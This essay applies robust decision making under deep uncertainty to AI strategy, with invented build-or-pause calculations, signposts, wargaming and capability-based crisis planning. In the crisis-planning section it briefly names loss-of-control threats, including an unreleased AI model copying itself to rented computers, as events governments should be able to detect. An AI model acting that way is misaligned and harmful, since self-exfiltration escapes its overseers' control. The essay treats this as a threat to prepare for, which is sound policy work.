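The scenarios do not include a model, so officials have to judge how a policy would perform. They may also find it hard to identify the cause of a failure. For example, a ministry might plan to pay for retraining with a tax on company profits, and conclude that the plan would work in the Augmented Growth scenario but not in Transformation Economy, where far more people lose their jobs and most of the profits go overseas. Either change could make the plan fail, and an ensemble of model runs that varied them separately would show whether one was enough.

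The vote also removed eight combinations that had passed the coherence test. The experts chose the five most diverse and informative combinations, which is sensible for a set that every department will use. But a particular policy might fail only in one of the other eight, so a department with an important decision could test its policy against those too, with little extra work.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review forecasts of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and to prepare for the scenarios that are plausible, serious and demanding without waiting for agreement on how likely they are. This advice is close to the reasoning behind robust decision making, but the report does not test strategies over an ensemble of its own.

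The report is more specific about signposts. Sarma and colleagues say that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both signposts are clear enough to monitor, but Sarma and colleagues chose them by judgement. In a vulnerability analysis, they would have worked backwards from the point at which a strategy fails and set the signposts early enough to leave time to respond.

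The Government Office for Science cites measurements showing that the length of software tasks AI could complete with about a 50% success rate rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, it would rise from 12 hours to 80, or two working weeks, in about eight months. An agency that needs two years to write a new rule would have to start long before the first trigger was reached. Sarma and colleagues warn more generally that annual assessments could be too slow.

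They also call for outsiders to test influential forecasting models by challenging the main assumptions, varying the inputs and comparing predictions with what happens. An exploratory analysis could vary the inputs of existing models.

### Policies described as safe in any future

Some policy analysts recommend actions that they expect to be worthwhile however AI develops. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) draws lessons from existing strategy documents, sets out six model strategies and ends with several "no-regret steps" that could begin a national strategy. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) considers whether AI will eliminate jobs, change them gradually or create new ones, and argues that the case for starting to act does not depend on knowing which.

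Lists like these can be ready in time for a decision and include steps officials can take now. They can also include measures that nobody knows how to put into an equation, such as building trust between agencies. But "no regret" is a strong claim. The government would regret a $1 billion retraining programme in a future where few people lose their jobs, since it could have spent the money on something else.

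"Low regret" is easier to defend, but the regret has to be quantified. A committee could do this without thousands of model runs. For ten proposed actions and the three possibilities for jobs, it could fill in a table of 30 cells with rough costs and benefits, then compare each action with the best alternative use of the money. This comparison would quickly expose any action that looks safe only because its supporters ignored its cost, but it would not reveal failures caused by combinations of conditions that the three possibilities leave out.

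### Proposals to build a model

Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two online forums where people discuss risks from AI, have proposed applying the full method to AI governance. One proposal would use an agent-based model, in which simulated companies, regulators and members of the public each follow their own rules. An algorithm would search for promising policies, and analysts would test them in tens of thousands of possible futures.

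A 2026 LessWrong post, *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, gives a detailed plan for building a free model with the EMA Workbench, searching its runs with PRIM, and letting policy institutes adapt the model to their own work. In a more ambitious version, a consultancy would adapt the model for them.

The example is a crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. China might block chip exports, block the imports that chip factories need, or invade. The factories might be destroyed, defended, captured intact, or shut down because staff stay at home. Three Chinese actions and four outcomes for the factories make 12 combinations. The United States may or may not have built its own factories, stockpiled chips and offered residence to Taiwanese engineers, and the Dutch government may or may not restrict exports of chip-making machines. These four yes-or-no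 questions raise the total to 12 × 2⁴, or 192, combinations. People in a workshop could not write a useful story about each one, but a computer could simulate them all in moments if someone supplied rules for what happens next.

Those rules are the difficult part, because how a government would respond to a blockade is much less well understood than how a reservoir fills. In water planning, building a suitable model is much of the work even when the physics is well understood. That experience suggests the post is too optimistic in giving the project the highest rating for feasibility, on the grounds that the method is well tested and should transfer without major obstacles.

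The author does identify several other risks. Institutes that all rely on one model could make the same mistake at the same time. AI companies could use a public version of the model to anticipate and outmanoeuvre the institutes. Signposts may also come too late, because governments and companies keep the relevant information secret until they act. The post suggests preparing for many different crises, which is expensive. The author is also unsure whether policy institutes have the staff to take part.

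The post proposes a project but includes no working model. The author was not aware of anyone doing such work for AI governance, although Sytsma had already published the automation study. A first project could be much smaller than the one proposed. For example, an analyst could take the growth model from Sytsma's second study, add a disputed relationship between the speed of deployment and the chance of losing control, and test a few rules for slowing deployment. Anyone who disagreed with the relationship could then change it and see whether a different rule performed best.

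## What the method can and cannot deliver for AI strategy

Much of the argument over AI strategy is about whether a country that could soon build a very powerful system should build it or pause. A small invented model illustrates what robust decision making can add to that argument. Its numbers are not estimates.

### Build now or pause

Suppose that building now carries a probability a of catastrophe. If the country pauses, a rival builds anyway with probability g, and because the rival is less careful, its system carries a risk of ka, which is k times as high. If the rival holds back, the country spends the delay on safety research and then builds at a lower risk, a(1 − d). The total risk under a pause is

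gka + (1 − g)a(1 − d).

Pausing is safer when this is less than a. Dividing by a and rearranging gives

g < d / (k − 1 + d).

The table shows how likely the rival can be to build before pausing becomes the more dangerous choice.

| | Rival's system 1.5 times as risky | Rival's system twice as risky |
|---|---|---|
| Delay removes 40% of the risk | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Delay removes 10% of the risk | 0.17 | 0.09 |

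The overall danger, a, cancels out, so an official who puts it at 1 percent and one who puts it at 30 percent should make the same choice if they agree on the other three numbers. The formula also shows that the case for building first depends on the rival being more dangerous. If k is 1, pausing is safer unless the rival is certain to build.

Analysts can look for the conditions in which pausing fails, meaning it is the more dangerous choice. Suppose they vary d from 0 to 0.5, k from 1 to 3 and g from 0 to 1, spreading the futures evenly. Pausing fails in about 75 percent of them. Most of the failures occur when the rival is more than 25 percent likely to build anyway. That single condition defines a box with a coverage of 90 percent and a density of 89 percent, so the rival's intentions matter most over these ranges.

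Pausing also delays the benefits of AI. Let c be the loss from that delay, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 1. With d = 0.4, k = 1.5 and g = 0.2, pausing lowers the risk by 0.22a, so it is better only if 0.22a exceeds c. If c is 0.01, a has to be above about 4.5 percent. The official who said 1 percent should now build and the one who said 30 percent should pause, so adding c brings back the dispute that the first version removed.

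Changing another assumption reverses the answer. Both versions assume that the rival's system never becomes a danger if the country builds first. Suppose instead that the rival builds with probability g whatever the country does, and that its system is just as risky if it comes second. Building now then carries a risk of roughly a + gka. If the pause itself causes no loss, pausing is safer for every value of g below 1, and the box that had a density of 89 percent no longer contains any failures.

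With the first version of the model, the two sides can argue about how much a delay would achieve, how much more dangerous the rival is, and how likely the rival is to go ahead, which is more useful than arguing about whether AI is dangerous. But someone had to question the model's structure to find that the answer depends on whether building first stops the rival, because no number of runs of that version would have shown it.

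### Lempert's case for the method in a time of rapid change

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that methods of this kind are most needed when society is changing quickly. The Great Acceleration is the past 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity and its effects on the planet. Lempert thinks some transformation of society is now inevitable and sure to surprise both experts and decision-makers. Advice based on predictions can then undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. He recommends using several models, revising plans as people learn, and working out solutions with the people affected.

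A companion essay, Lempert's *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025), argues that people need experts more than ever, because unaided intuition will fail them, but that rapid change makes it harder for experts, officials and the public to understand one another. Lempert wants experts to stop trying to predict the future and instead help find policies that turn out well whatever happens.

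Forecasts about AI can change a lot in a year. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken one year before. The median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Rewording a question can also shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. A ten-year plan designed around any one of these dates would be fragile.

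Policies that do well in every future are harder to deliver. The Inland Empire's chosen plan still failed in 25 of 200 futures, and in the build-or-pause model neither choice is always safer. If experts are sure to be surprised, as Lempert argues, they will also leave something important out of the ensembles they design for his own method.

### No validated model

A water agency can compare its river model with decades of measured flows, but nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. Sarma and colleagues note that AI forecasting lacks forecasts whose outcomes are known, so nobody can tell how far to trust the forecasters. *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a LessWrong introduction to these methods, lists the difficulty of validating complex models among the methods' main drawbacks.

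Borrowing a model from another field can make an analysis worse. *Rebooting AI Governance*, from the same series, gives the example of DICE, a well-known model of climate and the economy that assumes markets are in balance and people foresee the future perfectly. An analyst who attached DICE to a model of sudden AI progress would leave out surprise and panic. The essay favours agent-based models, which avoid those assumptions, but their rules for how people and organisations behave are no easier to check.

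How much validation a model needs depends on its use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ask whether a model's simplifications are "true enough" for the decision at hand. A model that can't predict when anything will happen may still show that a plan fails under conditions the plan's supporters consider plausible, but it can't show that a plan is safe, because the real danger may lie in something the model leaves out. So anyone using an unvalidated model of AI should trust the failures it finds more than the successes.

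Analysts can also build the main disagreements into the ensemble. Sarma and colleagues identify three that explain much of the dispute over timing: whether scaling up current methods is enough to reach human-level AI, how quickly capable systems would then spread through the economy, and how abruptly capabilities would grow. With two answers to each, an analyst would need eight versions of the model. If a strategy fails only in versions where AI spreads slowly, its supporters and critics know which disagreement to work on.

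### Rivals who respond

A rival government may speed up because another country has paused, or hold back because it can verify the pause. The probability g therefore depends partly on the strategy. An analyst who draws g from a fixed range treats it as independent of the strategy, as rainfall is independent of whether an agency builds a reservoir.

One remedy is to have people play the rival. Girven describes simulations, drawn from wargames and policy analysis, that let government agencies test their assumptions about advanced AI and see where experts' intuitions diverge. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, recommends making red teaming a routine part of planning, with colleagues attacking a plan as an opponent would. He observes that a team under pressure to deliver will resist doubts raised late. A wargame can produce moves that nobody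 had thought to model. Analysts can then add those moves to the model and test them in thousands of futures, more than any group of players could work through.

The pausing country can also watch its rival and resume building if the rival starts. Suppose it then finishes first with probability s, at the original risk a. This replaces k in the formula with k − s(k − 1). When the delay removes 10 percent of the risk and the rival's system is twice as risky, pausing without monitoring is safer only if g is below 0.09. If monitoring lets the country resume in time to finish first four times out of five, the threshold rises to 0.33. Without monitoring, a delay that removed 20 percent of the risk instead of 10 would raise the threshold only to 0.17. Monitoring might therefore strengthen the case for a pause more than a moderate improvement in safety research. However, a rival that knows it is being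 watched may hide its work, so s also belongs among the uncertainties.

### Surprises outside the ensemble

Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet its preparations did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to argue against planning for the most likely threat. A large ensemble of model runs can have the same fault, because even ten thousand runs of a pandemic model will not show the effect of spread without symptoms if the model has no input for it.

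Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments identify the capabilities they would need in many different crises. For example, officials can work out who would detect an unreleased AI model copying itself to rented computers, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need, without knowing how likely the event is.

Their pilot study replaced the simulation model with human judgement:

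1. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.
2. For each class they chose three two-way distinctions in advance, such as intended or unintended harm, and collected a written future for each of the eight combinations.
3. They listed 65 government capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed system.
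4. They judged whether each capability would apply in each future, whether the government could use it in time and whether it was indispensable, and then scored its effectiveness and side effects.
5. They ranked the capabilities under several decision rules.

Deciding in advance how scenarios should differ helps prevent a lopsided set. The US government once used 15 national planning scenarios to list the capabilities it needed, and 12 of them involved terrorism.

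Two general capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most of the rules. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, containing deployed systems passed in 32 percent of the futures, the highest share, while mobilising institutions passed in 4 percent. A government that funded only the general capabilities might therefore be able to coordinate a response but not stop the crisis.

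The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the ranking as tentative. General capabilities should be more useful in a surprise than plans for a single event, but people chose the list and could have left out the capability that matters.

### Catastrophes that count as one future

The domain criterion gives every failure the same weight. Suppose strategy P fails in 30 of 1,000 futures and strategy Q fails in 100. P scores higher, at 97 percent to Q's 90 percent, but almost nobody would choose P if its failures all end in human extinction and Q's are recessions.

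Analysts can avoid this mistake by giving catastrophe its own threshold, searching separately for the conditions that produce it, and reporting the result next to the overall count. Mengesha and colleagues include a rule that counts only the worst futures. They compared the capabilities needed in those futures with those needed in lesser catastrophes, which left only the means to contain computing power, AI models, deployed systems and infrastructure. This list is tentative because only seven of the futures were severe enough to threaten human survival. When several futures fitted the same combination, the team also kept the more severe ones, which helps keep catastrophes in the analysis but makes the shares even harder to interpret as probabilities.

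A worst-case rule has the opposite weakness, since one far-fetched future can decide the result. In a discussion of *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, its author accepts that the choice of worst cases can be arbitrary and says analysts must use judgement to select them.

The break-even formula is less help here than it was for water plans. If people value the loss from a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, a $10 billion programme that would prevent it is worth buying if the catastrophe has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. Hundreds of other programmes would pass the same test, and no government can pay for them all. To choose among them, a government would have to compare how much each reduces the risk per dollar, which again requires a model. Conventional risk ranking, by contrast, can leave out some risks entirely. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's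 security risk assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those judged likely to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

### Change faster than a study

The Lima water study took more than a year. The Government Office for Science's figures suggest that the length of task AI can complete doubles every three months, which would mean sixteenfold growth in a year. If analysts based the ranges in a similarly long AI study on the systems available at the start, their results would describe systems far less capable than those available at the end.

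A model that analysts rerun as evidence arrives would suit AI strategy better than a one-off study. Sarma and colleagues compare the monitoring this would require to quantitative finance, where traders follow many indicators at once. They suggest tracking the length of tasks AI can complete, its scores on private tests and how much AI researchers say it helps them. Different actions also call for different evidence. Safety measures should respond to new capabilities, while changes to workforce policy can wait for observed effects on jobs.

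The organisation has to be willing to revise its assumptions. Popper describes how the US armed services negotiate an approved set of planning scenarios with great difficulty, and then nobody wants to change them for fear of restarting the argument. An AI agency could avoid this by agreeing at the outset on a date or signpost at which it will revise its assumed ranges.

### Building models with language models

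Language models may shorten the work of turning people's descriptions of a problem into a working model. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure in which researchers and the people affected describe the problem in ordinary words. A language model then identifies the actions, uncertainties, goals and relationships, suggests how other people might see the problem, combines everything into one specification and writes it as a Python program. People check and correct the output at every step. The program can run in the EMA Workbench, so analysts can immediately sample futures and search for failures.

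Pei and colleagues tried the procedure with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on the textbook lake problem and on a wind-power company's bids in an electricity market. The program it wrote for each problem worked after a few rounds of correction. Success on the lake problem is weak evidence, because the standard program is public and the language model may have learned from it. The electricity problem is a better test, since earlier studies had programmed it in different ways. But both problems were hypothetical, and real participants are likely to contradict one another and leave things out. Pei and colleagues recommend using language models to help with a first draft rather than to do the planning.

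*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) goes further by having AI systems play the experts and stakeholders who build scenarios for the energy transition, and it adds random shocks to test the results. Analysts can run such a panel at any time and repeat it at little cost. It could help them rehearse a workshop or find arguments they had missed. But the real stakeholders haven't agreed to the results, and several characters played by the same model may share its blind spots. A simulated panel also can't give an agency's staff the confidence that comes from helping to build the model, as happened in Lima.

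Speed also creates a risk that nobody understands the finished model. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent without supporting real human understanding. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain an argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. A similar test would work for a policy model. Before relying on the model, an official could predict its result when the rival becomes twice as dangerous, then run it and explain any difference from the prediction. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

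### No single owner

In the successful water cases, one agency could act on the results. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that nobody has authority over all of advanced AI. Companies, cloud providers, governments and infrastructure operators each control a part.

Their interests differ too. Suppose a is 20 percent in the build-or-pause model, so the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.22 × 20, or 4.4 percentage points. Someone who counts the whole loss from a catastrophe would accept losses from the pause of up to 4.4 percent of that amount. A company that counts only a hundredth of the loss would accept at most 0.044 percent of the whole, even if it agreed with every number in the model.

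Mengesha also cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay. This is awkward for robust decision making, because an honest analysis of AI would show a wide range of possible thresholds. Mengesha argues that the parties can still tell one another what they would do. A public authority would describe a set of possible crises, and each company or agency would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

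The filed plans would also give analysts better rules for how others will behave. Companies may not want to file them, since vagueness gives them flexibility and a stronger bargaining position with regulators. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing resources, and requiring companies to post bonds that they forfeit if they fail to act.

Disagreement over values needs a different approach. *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 2021) discusses work by Lempert and Turner that applies the analysis separately for each competing worldview, so people can look for a compromise without first giving up their own group's outlook. For AI, one analysis might use the goals of people who most fear losing control of it, and another the goals of people who most fear falling behind a rival. The parties would then look for strategies acceptable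 in both. There may be no such strategy, and some values will probably have to lose, as a reader of *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* objects in a comment.

### AI decisions that suit the method now

The water cases suggest looking for a decision that is still open, that one body can make, and that has a measurable standard of success. Several AI decisions nearly meet these criteria.

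| Decision | Who can make it | Possible standard of success | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which emergency teams and legal powers to prepare | A national government | It can contain the incident in time | Good, with expert ratings if there is no model |
| When a warning sign should trigger new safeguards | A company or its regulator | Safeguards are ready before the dangerous capability arrives | Good |
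| How much to spend on withstanding AI accidents | A ministry, bank or grid operator | Benefits exceed the cost of incidents | Good |
| Which kinds of automation to subsidise | A finance ministry | Growth without a steep rise in inequality | Fair, as Sytsma's study shows, if safety is tested too |
| Whether the world should pause | Nobody alone | Disputed | Poor, except to clarify the argument |

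The second decision needs only a simple model. Mengesha and colleagues describe the "if-then commitments" that some AI companies have adopted, under which a dangerous capability triggers a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to prepare and a measured capability doubles every three months. The warning must then come three doublings early, at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the capability starts doubling every two months, the same warning gives only six months' notice and the safeguard arrives three months late. The company can therefore say that its plan fails whenever the doubling time falls below three months. It can respond by lowering the trigger or preparing the safeguard in advance. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers' published thresholds differ and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a system has crossed one, so the analysis should also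 vary the measurement error.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) is a starting point for the third decision. It describes four futures between radical abundance and catastrophe, in which AI brings large benefits but accidents reduce them by different amounts. Jackson argues that a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead by handling accidents better.

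In an invented example, the leading country gains 10 a year from AI and loses 6 to accidents. A second country starts three years later and gains the same 10, but loses only 4 because it spends on resilience. It catches up nine years after the leader began. If both countries' accident losses are halved, it catches up after 24 years. Spending on resilience therefore pays off sooner in futures where accidents do more damage. A ministry could vary the head start, the accident losses and the price of prevention to find where that spending stops being worthwhile.

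Other proposals would be worth testing once someone makes them specific enough. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep its later options open. An analyst could list the strategy's measures and search for futures in which they do harm, perhaps because a rival mistakes them for preparations to attack.

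A worldwide pause is the hardest case for the method because the parties disagree about both how to model the problem and what counts as success. Negotiators could still use the method to find out what each side would have to believe, and how good monitoring would have to be, for a pause to be the safer choice. Before arguing over the numbers, they should ask whether building first would stop a rival, since changing that assumption reversed the answer.
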